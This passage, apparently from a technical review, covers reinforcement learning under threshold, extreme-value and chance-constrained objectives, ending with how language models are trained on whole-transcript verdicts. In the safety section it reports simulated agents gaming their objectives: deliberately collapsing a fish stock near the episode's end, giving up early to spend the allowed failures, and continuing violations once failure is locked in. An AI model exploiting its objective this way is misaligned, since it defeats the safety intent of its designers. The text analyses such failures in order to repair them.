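| 0 | 0.67 | 33% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 80% | 44% |
| 6 | 0.06 | 94% | 48% |

The computation grows only polynomially with the number of drones and the episode's length, but each extra step of memory can multiply the number of states by the number of positions on the map.

Zolfimoselo and colleagues compared SubPO with a three-step memory on a 20 × 20 road grid with 20 steps per episode. Given equal computing time, the two methods did about equally well for teams of up to six drones, and the three-step memory did better for teams of ten or more. With 20 times as much computing time, SubPO scored up to 6% higher than the three-step memory for teams of up to 15, but did worse for 30 drones.

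The guarantee depends on roads regaining value after a drone observes them. If a road has value only the first time it is observed, as in a survey that counts each place once, $c_m$ is 1 for every memory shorter than the episode, and the guarantee falls to zero.

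## What changes when the verdict asks whether a total clears a bar?

A survey that covers half the ground usually earns part of the credit, but a driver who reaches the airport just after the gate closes earns none. Xu and Mannor (2011), in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, use the airport example to motivate a threshold objective. If $R=\sum_h r_h$ is the episode's total and b is the bar, the agent should maximise

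$$P_\pi(R\ge b)$$

instead of the expected total. The logistic verdict is a smooth version of this rule, and "all steps correct" is the special case in which R counts the correct steps and b equals the number of steps.

### Safe or bold

Suppose the bar is 10 and one step is left. The agent can take a safe action, which adds 2, or a risky one, which adds 0 or 6 with equal probability.

| Total so far | Chance of success if safe | Chance of success if bold |
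|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 0% | 50% |

Being bold adds 3 on average, so an agent that maximises the expected total is always bold. It succeeds half the time, whether its current total is 5 or 8. An agent that checks its total plays safe at 8 and is bold at 5. If the two totals are equally likely, this second agent succeeds 75% of the time.

Xu and Mannor give an example with the same percentages in which maximising the expected total leads to caution. The bar is 0. The first step adds or subtracts 1, and the agent can then add nothing or gamble on +1 or −2. The gamble loses 0.5 on average, so an agent that maximises the expected total never takes it, even at −1, where it is the only way to succeed. Whether a bar makes an agent cautious or bold therefore depends on how far away the bar is.

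### Carrying the running total

The remedy is to add the running total, c, to the state. The verdict is then a Markov reward, which pays 1 at the end of the episode if c ≥ b and 0 otherwise. Let $W_h(s,c)$ be the best chance of success at step h from state s with total c. After the last step, $W_{H+1}(s,c)$ equals this final reward. The earlier values follow from

$$W_h(s,c)=\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[W_{h+1}(s',\,c+r)\big],$$

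where r and s′ are the random reward and next state. If the same two actions are available at every step, the recursion gives these results:

| Total so far | One step left | Two steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | safe, 100% | either, 100% |
| 6 | bold, 50% | safe, 100% |
| 5 | bold, 50% | bold, 75% |
| 3 | either, 0% | either, 50% |
| 0 | either, 0% | bold, 25% |

At a total of 6, the agent should be bold if one step is left and safe if two are left, so it needs the step number as well as the total. It needs nothing else from the past. Xu and Mannor prove that some policy based on the state, step and running total does as well as any history-dependent policy. Random choices don't help either, because a random policy's chance of success is an average over deterministic policies, at least one of which does as well as the average.

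They tested the method on a machine that wears out over 20 steps and costs a random amount to replace. They computed a separate policy for each of five targets, which were to keep the total cost within 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9. In 1,000 simulations of each policy, the policy computed for a target met it more often than any other policy did, including one that minimised the expected cost.

Some researchers store the amount still needed instead of the total so far. *R2L* (2025) uses this to maximise the chance of reaching a target return, and *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) uses it to minimise the chance of falling short. When the bar is fixed, either number can be calculated from the other. Storing the amount still needed also lets one table work for several bars, since an agent with 8 points and a bar of 10 faces the same choice as one with 18 points and a bar of 20.

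### What the larger state costs

If rewards are whole numbers between −K and K, the total after T steps has at most 2TK + 1 possible values. With 20 steps and K = 100, that means up to 4,001 values for each original state. This is manageable, but the number depends on the units. Counting in cents instead of dollars makes the table about 100 times larger.

When rewards are continuous, the total can take infinitely many values, so Xu and Mannor round each reward down to a grid with spacing ε/T. They prove that the policy computed from the rounded rewards clears the bar b at least as often as any policy can clear the higher bar b + ε. For the same 20 steps and ε = 1, the rounded total can take 80,001 values.

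Comparing the total with a higher bar is a weakness when a plan reaches the target exactly. With a grid spacing of 0.3, for example, the planner would round the safe reward of 2 down to 1.8. It would then calculate that the safe action leaves an agent at 8 short of 10, and would choose the bold action, which halves the chance of success.

No clever algorithm is likely to avoid large tables in every case, because Xu and Mannor prove that the problem is NP-hard. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem, in which a traveller picks items worth at least V in total without exceeding a weight limit W. The agent considers the items one at a time. Skipping an item is safe and earns nothing. Taking item i earns its value $v_i$, but the agent survives only with probability $2^{-w_i}$, where $w_i$ is the item's weight, and otherwise suffers a huge loss. The chance of surviving every choice is

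$$\prod_{i\ \text{taken}}2^{-w_i}=2^{-\sum w_i}.$$

The agent can therefore reach V with probability at least $2^{-W}$ exactly when a suitable set of items exists. (For heavy items, these probabilities have too many digits to write out, but dividing all the exponents by the same large number and rounding carefully solves this.) Unlike an agent facing the 20-step lock, the agent in this proof knows every reward and probability, so its difficulty is computation rather than missing information.

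### Other functions of the total

The same recursion works for any function f of the total if the final reward is f(c) instead of 0 or 1. The next table applies five functions to the choice between safe and bold, with x standing for the final total minus 10.

| Aim | f(x) | Best action from 8 | Best action from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average total | $x$ | bold | bold |
| Clear the bar | 1 if $x\ge 0$, otherwise 0 | safe | bold |
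| Smallest average shortfall | $\min(x,0)$ | safe | bold |
| Land close to 10 | $-\lvert x\rvert$ | safe | either |
| Avoid large misses in either direction | $-x^2$ | safe | safe |

According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), Bäuerle and Ott introduced the running total in 2011 to optimise conditional value-at-risk, the average result in the worst x% of episodes. Bäuerle and Rieder extended it to more general utility functions in 2014.

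In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) use the running total, which they call "stock", in a backward calculation. For each state and stock, their method keeps the whole probability distribution of future totals instead of a single expected value, then chooses the action whose distribution scores best. They prove that this can optimise the average of any function of the total when episodes have a limited length and rewards aren't discounted. The method also handles some objectives that aren't averages of this kind.

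They report that without stock, distributional methods can optimise only exponential utilities. If $c$ is the total so far and $x$ is the reward still to come, then $e^{\lambda(c+x)}=e^{\lambda c}e^{\lambda x}$. The factor $e^{\lambda c}$ is positive and the same for every option, so the total so far never changes which option is best.

Pires and colleagues' guarantee for long discounted runs requires that a small change in the total cause only a proportionally small change in the score, but a pass/fail score jumps at the bar. In their counterexample, one action earns 1 and ends the run, while the other earns 0 and lets the agent try again. Any positive total passes. The agent can always put off the first action by one more step and still pass, so the algorithm can produce an agent that puts it off forever and never passes. A fixed deadline prevents this.

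They also trained a neural network agent to play the video game Pong with its stock as an extra input. By changing the starting stock, they could make the same trained agent aim for different final scores.

A reward that arrives only at the end can still slow learning. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) notes that sparse rewards are a practical problem for conditional value-at-risk, and that developers often respond by capping rewards or designing special training curricula.

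### Keeping score after training

An agent with a fixed policy normally doesn't need rewards after training. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that the agent still needs them if its policy depends on a running total of rewards. For example, a robot trained with motion-capture sensors that measured its rewards can't update its total without those sensors.

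A learned model can predict the missing rewards, but it usually predicts an average. If the agent in the first example has 8 or 5 points with equal probability, the model predicts 6.5. The agent is then always bold and succeeds 50% of the time instead of 75%.

Vamplew and Foale show that the best plan can also depend on whether the agent sees its actual rewards. In their example, the score is the lower of an agent's totals on two objectives. One route earns 4 points on a random objective, after which the agent can earn 4 on either one. An agent that sees its rewards chooses the objective it still lacks and scores 4. An agent that sees only a reward model's prediction, an average of 2 points on each objective, chooses the wrong one half the time and scores 2 on average. It would do better on another route, which always earns 3 points on each objective. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend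 using the reward model during training too if the real rewards won't be available later, so that the agent learns to take the reliable route.

### When the best or worst step decides

Some verdicts depend on a single extreme step. A chemist may judge a search by the best compound it finds, and a network can send data only as fast as the slowest link on the route allows. Cui and Yu (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective*, handle such rules by replacing the sum in the Bellman equation with another operation, g:

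$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow g\big(r,\ \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big).$$

For the network, g is the minimum. Cui and Yu prove that these updates converge if a change in g's second input never changes the output by a larger amount. In a deterministic environment, the resulting policy is optimal if raising the second input also never lowers the output. The minimum and maximum meet both conditions.

*To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) shows with an example that the method fails when rewards are random. The agent first earns 6, then chooses between two lotteries, each with two equally likely rewards. Its score is the highest reward in the episode.

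| Lottery | Average reward | Possible scores | True average score | Maximum of 6 and the average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or 0 | 6 | 12 or 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 9 or 7 | 8 | 9 or 7 | 8 | 8 |

The first lottery is better because the earlier 6 protects the agent from the 0. The modified Bellman equation averages the lottery before comparing it with 6, so it loses this protection and picks the second lottery. In general,

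$$\mathbb{E}[\max(6,X)]\ \ge\ \max(6,\mathbb{E}[X]).$$

The updates converge in either case, so a developer who watches only for convergence won't notice the error. Veviurko and colleagues trace it to a 2006 paper by Quah and Quek that swapped the expectation and the maximum. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) corrected the derivation, but the values it defines still differ from the expected maximum when outcomes are random.

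The repair is to carry the highest reward so far, y. Ignoring discounting, the recursion becomes

$$M_h(s,y)=\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[M_{h+1}(s',\max(y,r))\big],\qquad M_{H+1}(s,y)=y.$$

With y = 6, the two lotteries now have their correct values, 9 and 8. With y = 0, their values are 6 and 8, so the second is better. The preference switches at y = 4, so no value function that omits y can always rank them correctly.

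### Turning a rule into ordinary rewards

*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) also adds a summary of past rewards to the state, but it sets each new reward to the change in the score. When the score is the maximum reward, the summary $y$ is the highest reward so far, and a reward of $r$ is replaced by $\max(0,r-y)$. An agent whose original rewards are 6 and then 12 receives 6 twice, which adds up to its score of 12. These increments telescope, and the larger state makes them Markov, so standard algorithms can run without modification, even in random environments.

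Nägele and colleagues compare this with Cui and Yu's method on a verdict set by the worst step. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 90% and −2 otherwise. The best policy gambles after 1 and takes the 0 after −1, averaging −0.15. Cui and Yu's method always takes the 0 and averages −0.5. Part of the gap comes from treating the end of the episode as a reward of 0, which makes earning 1 count no more than earning 0. Without that, the method would always gamble and average −0.2, still below the best policy.

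The summary stays small for many rules. A product needs only one number. The Sharpe ratio, which is an investment's average return divided by its standard deviation, needs three: the average return, the average squared return and the number of steps.

In one experiment, Nägele and colleagues penalised a simulated lunar lander for its highest speed. Their agents found better compromises between speed and other goals than agents penalised for squared speed at every step. Optimising the exact Sharpe ratio helped less. It produced a ratio of 13.3 on training data, compared with 10.5 for a standard additive approximation, but both scored about 0.5 on later market data.

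*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the state unchanged and makes the value function predict several statistics of the future rewards. For an average, it predicts the number of future rewards, n, and their sum, S. One step earlier, these become n + 1 and S + r, where r is the reward for that step. Dividing the sum by the number gives the average. For the range, the value function predicts the highest and lowest rewards.

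In a deterministic environment, this evaluates a fixed policy exactly. Finding the best policy also requires that an earlier reward never reverse the ranking of two continuations, and an average can violate this condition when episodes vary in length. Suppose one continuation earns 4 and stops, while another earns 5 three times. After a first reward of 0, the longer one gives the higher average (3.75 against 2), but after a first reward of 10, the shorter one does (7 against 6.25). An agent choosing between them therefore also needs the number and sum of its past rewards.

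Tang and colleagues extend the predictions to whole distributions for random environments, but they leave to future work a full study of the gap between expected scores and scores of expected rewards. They report a Sharpe ratio of 1.12 on test data, against 0.48 for Nägele and colleagues' method. This is weak evidence that Tang and colleagues' method is better, because each method had only five runs and the standard deviations were 0.92 and 0.79.

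In the lunar lander experiments, the agents' behavior depended on the rule used to score an episode. Agents trained to maximize the highest reward in an episode fired their engines aggressively and often flew erratically, while agents trained to maximize the lowest reward descended cautiously. When the rule was the sum minus the variance, the lander stayed in the air until the mission ended, because both good and bad landings produce extreme rewards, which increase the variance.

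## What changes when one safety violation fails the whole episode?

The lander that learned from its lowest reward flew cautiously because one bad step determined its whole score. Safety rules often work this way. A drone operator may tolerate any number of slow flights but no collisions. But in a random environment even the best policy may collide occasionally, so the operator has to decide how much risk to allow. The operator can limit either the average number of violations or the share of episodes that contain any, and a policy can meet one limit but not the other.

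### Counting violations or counting failed episodes

Let $U_h$ be 1 if the agent commits a violation at step $h$ and 0 otherwise, so $N=\sum_h U_h$ is the number of violations in the episode. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below a cap $d$. If each violation costs 1, the constraint is $\mathbb{E}[N]\le d$. Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the standard reference for this framework. A chance constraint instead caps the probability of at least one violation at $\delta$, so $P(N\ge1)\le\delta$.

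Suppose 1% of policy A's episodes contain 50 violations each and the rest contain none, while 30% of policy B's episodes contain one violation each.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected violations per episode | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Episodes with a violation | 1% | 30% | 5% |

The cap on expected violations allows B and rejects A, while the chance constraint allows A and rejects B. Which limit is appropriate depends on the harm. If each violation sends one customer's records to a stranger, the cap is appropriate because A does more damage. If the first violation is a crash, the chance constraint is appropriate because B crashes thirty times as often as A.

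The cap on expected violations is easier to work with because $\mathbb{E}[N]$ is a sum of step costs, so it is linear in the occupancy measure. Lu and Yi (2026) point out in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that a linear program can find the best policy if the transition probabilities are known. But *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that this constraint limits an average and guarantees nothing about individual trajectories. With a cap of 1, for example, a policy could commit one violation in every episode.

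The chance constraint depends on a holistic verdict. An episode is safe only if every step is safe, so

$$P(N\ge1)=1-\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{h}(1-U_h)\Big],$$

which is the all-success rule applied to safety.

### The union bound and its price

A safe episode has N = 0 and a failed one has N of at least 1, so N is never smaller than the 0-or-1 record of whether the episode failed. Averaging over episodes gives

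$$P(N\ge1)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[N]=\sum_h P(U_h=1).$$

This is the union bound, or Boole's inequality. A designer who wants at most 5% of episodes to fail can therefore require $\mathbb{E}[N]\le0.05$ and use any CMDP algorithm. Every policy that meets this requirement also keeps the failure rate within 5%.

The substitution can exclude good policies, however. The ratio of the bound to the true probability is

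$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N]}{P(N\ge1)}=\mathbb{E}[N\mid N\ge1],$$

the average number of violations in a failed episode. For B this is 1, so the bound is exact. For A it is 50, so the bound gives a failure probability of 50% when the true figure is 1%. To pass the 0.05 limit with 50 violations per failure, A would have to fail in no more than 0.1% of its episodes.

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) proves that the substitution loses at most about λδ in expected reward if the agent can represent any policy. Here λ is the rate at which the best reward rises as the designer relaxes the limit on the average share of unsafe steps. The loss is small if staying safe reduces reward only slightly, but it can be large if safety competes strongly with the task.

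In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) measured how much a method based on the union bound raised the average cost for a simulated vehicle that had to avoid a restricted area. With a required safety probability of 60%, the average cost was 4,122 under the best policy and 5,822 under the union-bound method.

They also show that a penalty for every unsafe step can favour the less safe policy. Suppose one policy enters the restricted area at the first of three steps with probability 10% and then stays there. Another enters at the last step with probability 20%. The first policy averages 0.3 unsafe steps per episode and the second averages 0.2, so if they are otherwise equal, a per-step penalty of any size favours the second policy, which fails twice as often.

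### One extra bit

The exact failure probability becomes additive if the state includes a flag, f, that is 0 until the first violation and 1 afterwards. The designer charges a cost of 1 for a violation only if the flag is still 0. The total cost is then

$$\sum_h(1-f_h)\,U_h=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } N\ge1,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The expected cost is now 0.01 for A and 0.30 for B, which are their failure probabilities. The flag at most doubles the number of states, and it turns the chance constraint into an ordinary CMDP constraint. If the agent has not yet failed, its chance of failing later follows from a backward calculation:

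$$q_h(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[U_h+(1-U_h)\,q_{h+1}(s')\big].$$

Schmid and colleagues use the flag to find the best policy for a known environment. They give the agent a bonus λ for finishing without a violation, solve the resulting ordinary problem, and repeat with different values of λ until the policy is just safe enough. The best solution may be a mixture of two deterministic policies, with the agent choosing one at random at the start of each episode.

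Suppose a cautious policy earns a reward of 4 and fails in 1% of episodes, while a bold one earns 10 and fails in 21%. If the limit is 5%, the agent can use the bold policy in one episode out of five. It then fails in 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5% of episodes and earns 5.2 on average. But the limit holds only on average across episodes, so if each episode is a taxi ride, one passenger in five faces a 21% risk.

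In *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) study a rolling constraint that requires the agent, from any safe state, to stay safe for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − α. They prove that some optimal policy chooses between at most two actions in each state by tossing a weighted coin.

In one test, the agent had to steer a point past several dangerous regions. A deterministic policy took a detour and earned 0.87 on average. A randomized policy sometimes cut through the middle and otherwise took a wider detour, and it earned 1.83. Both entered a dangerous region in 17% of runs. The randomized policy lost its advantage when the limit on such runs was above about 22%, because a deterministic policy could then cut through every time.

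On Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated navigation tasks, combining two trained policies helped only where the reward grew at an increasing rate as the cost limit rose. The theory assumes one coin toss per episode to choose between the policies, but the agents tossed the coin at every step, so the support for the method comes from the measured rewards and costs.

Rolling constraints are useful for agents that run indefinitely, because even a tiny risk per step eventually makes failure almost certain. But risk still accumulates across windows. With a 5% risk in each window, an agent can fail in up to 40% of runs that last ten windows. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) calls it an open challenge to find policies for infinite runs without conservative approximations.

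### Nothing left to lose

Once the flag is 1, further violations can't make the verdict worse, so an optimal agent keeps breaking the rule if doing so is convenient. The 50 violations in policy A's failed episodes could therefore be deliberate.

In vehicle simulations by Schmid and colleagues, the vehicle with the flag kept driving through the restricted area after entering it, while the vehicle with a penalty for each unsafe step left as quickly as possible. Both were safe in 90% of runs, but the vehicle with the flag had a lower average cost (7,260 versus 7,580).

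A penalty for each unsafe step doesn't always prevent deliberate harm either. In another simulation, the agent had to catch as many fish as possible over 100 steps while keeping the stock above a critical level with probability 75%. The agent with the flag fished more aggressively early on and, when the risk of collapse was high, tried to catch whatever remained. The agent with the repeated penalty waited until near the end, when few penalties were left, and then caused a collapse on purpose. The agent with the flag caught 130 units, and the one with the repeated penalty caught 122.

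An agent may also fail deliberately from the start. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with probability 60% and use as little energy as possible. Under the standard solution, the robot often gave up and stayed near the start, which saved energy and used up the permitted failures.

Their fix is to minimise energy use only in successful runs. If the designer just ignored the energy used in failed runs, the agent could keep a high-energy run out of the score by crashing. They prevent this by letting the optimiser exclude high-energy successful runs too, as long as the remaining successes make up 60% of all runs. A high-energy run can then succeed without affecting the score, so the agent gains nothing by crashing. The state must include the energy used so far.

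The table gives average energy use over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Course | Failed runs, standard | Failed runs, repaired | Successful runs, standard | Successful runs, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 6.85 | 16.38 | 16.23 |
| Wall with a slit | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.23 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 6.83 | 13.30 | 12.63 |
| Round obstacles | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.21 | 7.04 |

With the repair, the robot tried to complete the task even in the runs that failed. The successful runs used less energy because the robot took shorter, riskier routes. But this objective still gives the robot no incentive to limit the damage after an accident.

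The simplest way to limit that damage is to stop the episode at the first violation or hand control to a safe shutdown procedure. If policy A stopped after its first violation, it would average 0.01 violations per episode and pass both limits in the first table. If stopping is impossible, as it is for an aircraft in flight, the designer can keep both limits or add a penalty for each further violation.

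Another option is to limit the conditional value-at-risk, the average cost in the worst episodes. In their worst 5% of episodes, A averages 10 violations and B averages 1, so this measure reflects how bad a failure is. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) derives policy gradients for such constraints and for caps on the probability of a high total cost.

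### What the training methods guarantee

The most common method combines reward $R$ and cost $N$ into one objective, the Lagrangian $\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda(\mathbb{E}[N]-d)$, where $d$ is the cap on average cost. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the average cost is above the cap and lowers it when the cost is below. Even if training converges to a policy that meets the constraint, the agent may exceed the cap many times during training. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a trained agent can also stay within its budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions. Its remedy is to check each action during the run against a threshold based on the remaining budget and time.

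An algorithm can also follow the gradient of the joint safety probability directly. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022) gave an explicit formula for this gradient, the first to their knowledge, in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. One can derive such a gradient from the policy gradient in the first section by setting $V(\tau)$ to 1 for a safe episode and 0 for a failed one. This targets the right quantity, but the signal is sparse. If an agent fails in 1% of episodes, 53% of batches of 64 episodes contain no failure, and those batches provide no information about how to avoid one. A 2023 paper by the same authors introduces a less noisy version of the gradient.

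In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) developed a method for both expected costs and chance constraints. Each update stays as close as possible to the direction that improves task performance while satisfying a condition designed to keep the policy safe. If the starting policy is safe, the estimates have little bias, and each update uses enough episodes, then with high probability violations of the constraint stay small throughout training.

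In practice, learning tended to stall under the exact chance constraint, possibly because the signal was too sparse. An additive cost based on the union bound replaced it, which also encourages the robot to keep some distance from the limits. A humanoid robot learned to walk in simulation with far fewer violations than under PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm, and eventually earned a similar reward. On a squatting task, the method was safer than a PPO-based Lagrangian method and performed about as well. PPO with a fixed penalty did equally well if the penalty was chosen carefully, but the right size varied from task to task. The trained policies also worked on a real humanoid and a small drone.

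The experiments didn't meet all the conditions of the theorem. For a policy with 10,000 parameters, gradient components of at most 1, a sampling error of 0.01 and 99% confidence at each update, the formula gives about three billion episodes per update. The observed safety is therefore evidence for the method, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Some methods aim for no violations. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) moves the safety constraint into the state and reshapes the reward so that a standard algorithm can learn to stay within the safety budget in every episode. If the budget is zero violations, the state needs only a flag for whether a violation has occurred.

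Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, learn which actions are unsafe separately from learning which ones earn reward. The agent receives a damage signal, D, when it violates a constraint. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) gives the equation for the resulting barrier function:

$$B(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{I}(D)+\max_{a'}B(s',a')\big],$$

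where $\mathbb{I}(D)$ is 0 if there is no damage and −∞ if there is. Any chance of damage, however small, makes the average −∞. One observed violation is therefore enough to rule out an action permanently, and the agent also learns to avoid actions that could lead to a state with no safe way out. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) extends the idea to a fixed budget of damage by adding the remaining budget to the state.

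The drawbacks of this approach are that the agent learns about dangers by experiencing them, and that no policy qualifies if every action carries even a one-in-a-million risk. *ProSh* (2025) is more flexible. It gives the agent a risk budget and, if the agent's choice would exceed that budget, blends the choice with the safest known action. Its safety bounds depend on how accurately the agent estimates future costs.

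### Learning what counts as a violation

So far, the agent has been told when it commits a violation. But an overseer may know only that a drive was unsafe, and have no full list of what makes driving unsafe. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) learn the violations from such labels. The evaluator sees the whole trajectory and then labels segments of it, or all of it at once in simple tasks. A segment is unsafe if it contains even one unsafe moment, so good steps can't offset a bad one. This clear rule makes labels more consistent.

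If $p(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a state and action are safe, a segment is safe with probability

$$\prod_t p(s_t,a_t).$$

This product is hard to fit directly. If the model starts at 0.5 for every step, the product for 100 steps is about $10^{-30}$, which makes the gradients unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier. The only steps this mislabels are safe steps in unsafe segments. With enough data, the classifier marks a step as unsafe if the step appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

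Segment length therefore matters. Suppose each step has an independent 2% chance of being a violation. In a 20-step segment, a safe step shares the segment with at least one violation 32% of the time, so the classifier marks it as safe. In a 50-step segment, this happens 63% of the time, so the classifier marks every step as unsafe. If the violation rate falls to 1%, the 50-step figure drops to 39% and the classifier marks safe steps as safe again.

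These errors all make the agent more cautious, so it may avoid harmless behaviour. But if the labels cover every state, a policy that meets the cost limit under the learned violations also meets it under the true ones. The guarantee concerns expected costs, because Chirra and colleagues train the agent with a Lagrangian method. The algorithm requests labels only for trajectories with enough unfamiliar states, which saves the evaluator's time. The agents performed almost as well as agents that knew the true costs in several benchmark and driving tasks.

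The method assumes that a violation is visible in the current state and action. If deleting a file is unsafe only without a backup, the state must record whether the agent has made one. *TraCeS* (2025) also estimates each step's contribution to a violation from labels on whole trajectories. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) addresses the case where designers know neither the costs nor the acceptable total, so its method must infer both.

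### Proving that failures are rare

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as a violation, showing that a policy rarely commits one takes many episodes. If a policy fails with probability δ in each episode, the chance of no failures in n test episodes is $(1-\delta)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below δ, a tester needs about 3/δ episodes without a failure. That means 299 episodes for a limit of 1% and about three million for a limit of one in a million.

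Policies close to the limit are harder to certify. These are the approximate numbers of episodes needed for 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 5%:

| Observed failure rate | Episodes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 59 |
| 4% | 1,040 |
| 4.5% | 4,650 |
| 4.9% | 126,000 |

An optimiser that maximises reward tends to use all the risk it is allowed, which puts its policies in the bottom rows. Some algorithms check the constraint only on a sample of runs. *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, requires the appropriate quantile of simulated runs to satisfy it. If 5 of 100 runs fail, the sample meets a 5% limit, but the true failure rate could easily be 10%. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) instead tightens the constraints during training until the policy reaches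 the required safety probability with a chosen level of confidence.

A developer who tests many policies and chooses one that passes may choose one that passed by luck. Suppose the developer tests 100 policies for 59 episodes each, and every policy has a true failure rate of 6%. Each has only a 2.6% chance of finishing without a failure, but the chance that at least one does is 93%. To avoid this problem, the developer can test the chosen policy again on fresh episodes.

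Lu and Yi avoid testing each policy separately. Their algorithm estimates the environment's transition probabilities, then calculates the failure probability under the worst transitions that are still consistent with the data. The state includes the remaining cost budget. With high probability, the result is a valid upper limit for every policy at once, including one the developer chooses after seeing the data. For S states and A actions, the number of samples required is on the order of

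$$\frac{SA}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\rho^2}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\right),$$

where ε is the permitted loss of reward and ρ is a safety margin: the algorithm competes with the best policy whose failure probability is at least ρ below the limit. Halving the margin quadruples the first term in the brackets. Lu and Yi prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

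The result assumes that the learner can sample any action in any state, as in a simulator, and that each action has only a few possible next states. It also assumes a planner that can find the best certified policy. Chance constraints can make that search very hard, even when the learner has enough data.

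## Do language models that read their whole history escape the problem?

Many of the difficulties so far arise because the state leaves out part of the past. A language model seems to avoid them, because it reads everything in its transcript before it writes the next token. If so, developers could train it on almost any verdict without looking for step rewards. The argument has three steps:

1. The model's action is to write the next token, and its state is the text so far. The final state therefore contains the whole transcript.
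2. Any verdict on the transcript is then a Markov reward, which pays nothing until the last token and $V(\tau)$ at that point.
3. Policy gradient methods need only this total, so nobody has to work out what each token contributed.

The editor's rule fits this argument well because a model writing the second part of the report has the first part in its input and can therefore learn to match its units.

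Developers often use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for this kind of training. As Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, describe it, the method samples a group of attempts at the same task, scores each one, and turns the scores into advantages:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

It then multiplies the gradient of every token in attempt i by the same $A_i$. If two of eight reports pass, every token in those two gets a weight of 1.73, and every token in the other six gets −0.58.

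### Token rewards that add up to the verdict

Training on the whole verdict doesn't rule out finding step rewards afterwards. In a deterministic environment, the per-token advantages telescope, so they add up to the verdict minus the policy's average verdict.

There is a similar identity for language models that pay a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it in *From r to Q* (2024), and *2D-DPO* (2024) writes out the steps. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model, β the strength of the penalty, and π* the best policy under that penalty. For a token with reward $r_t$,

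$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t),$$

where V* is the best achievable future reward after subtracting the penalty. Adding this up over the transcript gives

$$V(\tau)=V^*(s_0)+\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The first term depends only on the prompt, so it acts as a baseline. Suppose the reference model writes each part in metric 80% of the time, independently, and β is 1. The baseline is then 0.774, and treating each part as a single token gives these log-ratios:

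| Report | First part | Second part | Sum | Sum plus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric, metric | 0.091 | 0.135 | 0.226 | 1 |
| Metric, imperial | 0.091 | −0.865 | −0.774 | 0 |
| Imperial, metric | −0.479 | −0.295 | −0.774 | 0 |
| Imperial, imperial | −0.479 | 0.705 | 0.226 | 1 |

Like RUDDER's rewards, these reproduce the editor's verdict because they depend on the earlier text.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) used this idea to score steps of mathematical reasoning after training only on verdicts about whole answers. Its models outperformed the baselines on a standard set of problems, and extra training on step labels did not help. *AgentRM* (2025) applied the same formula to agents.

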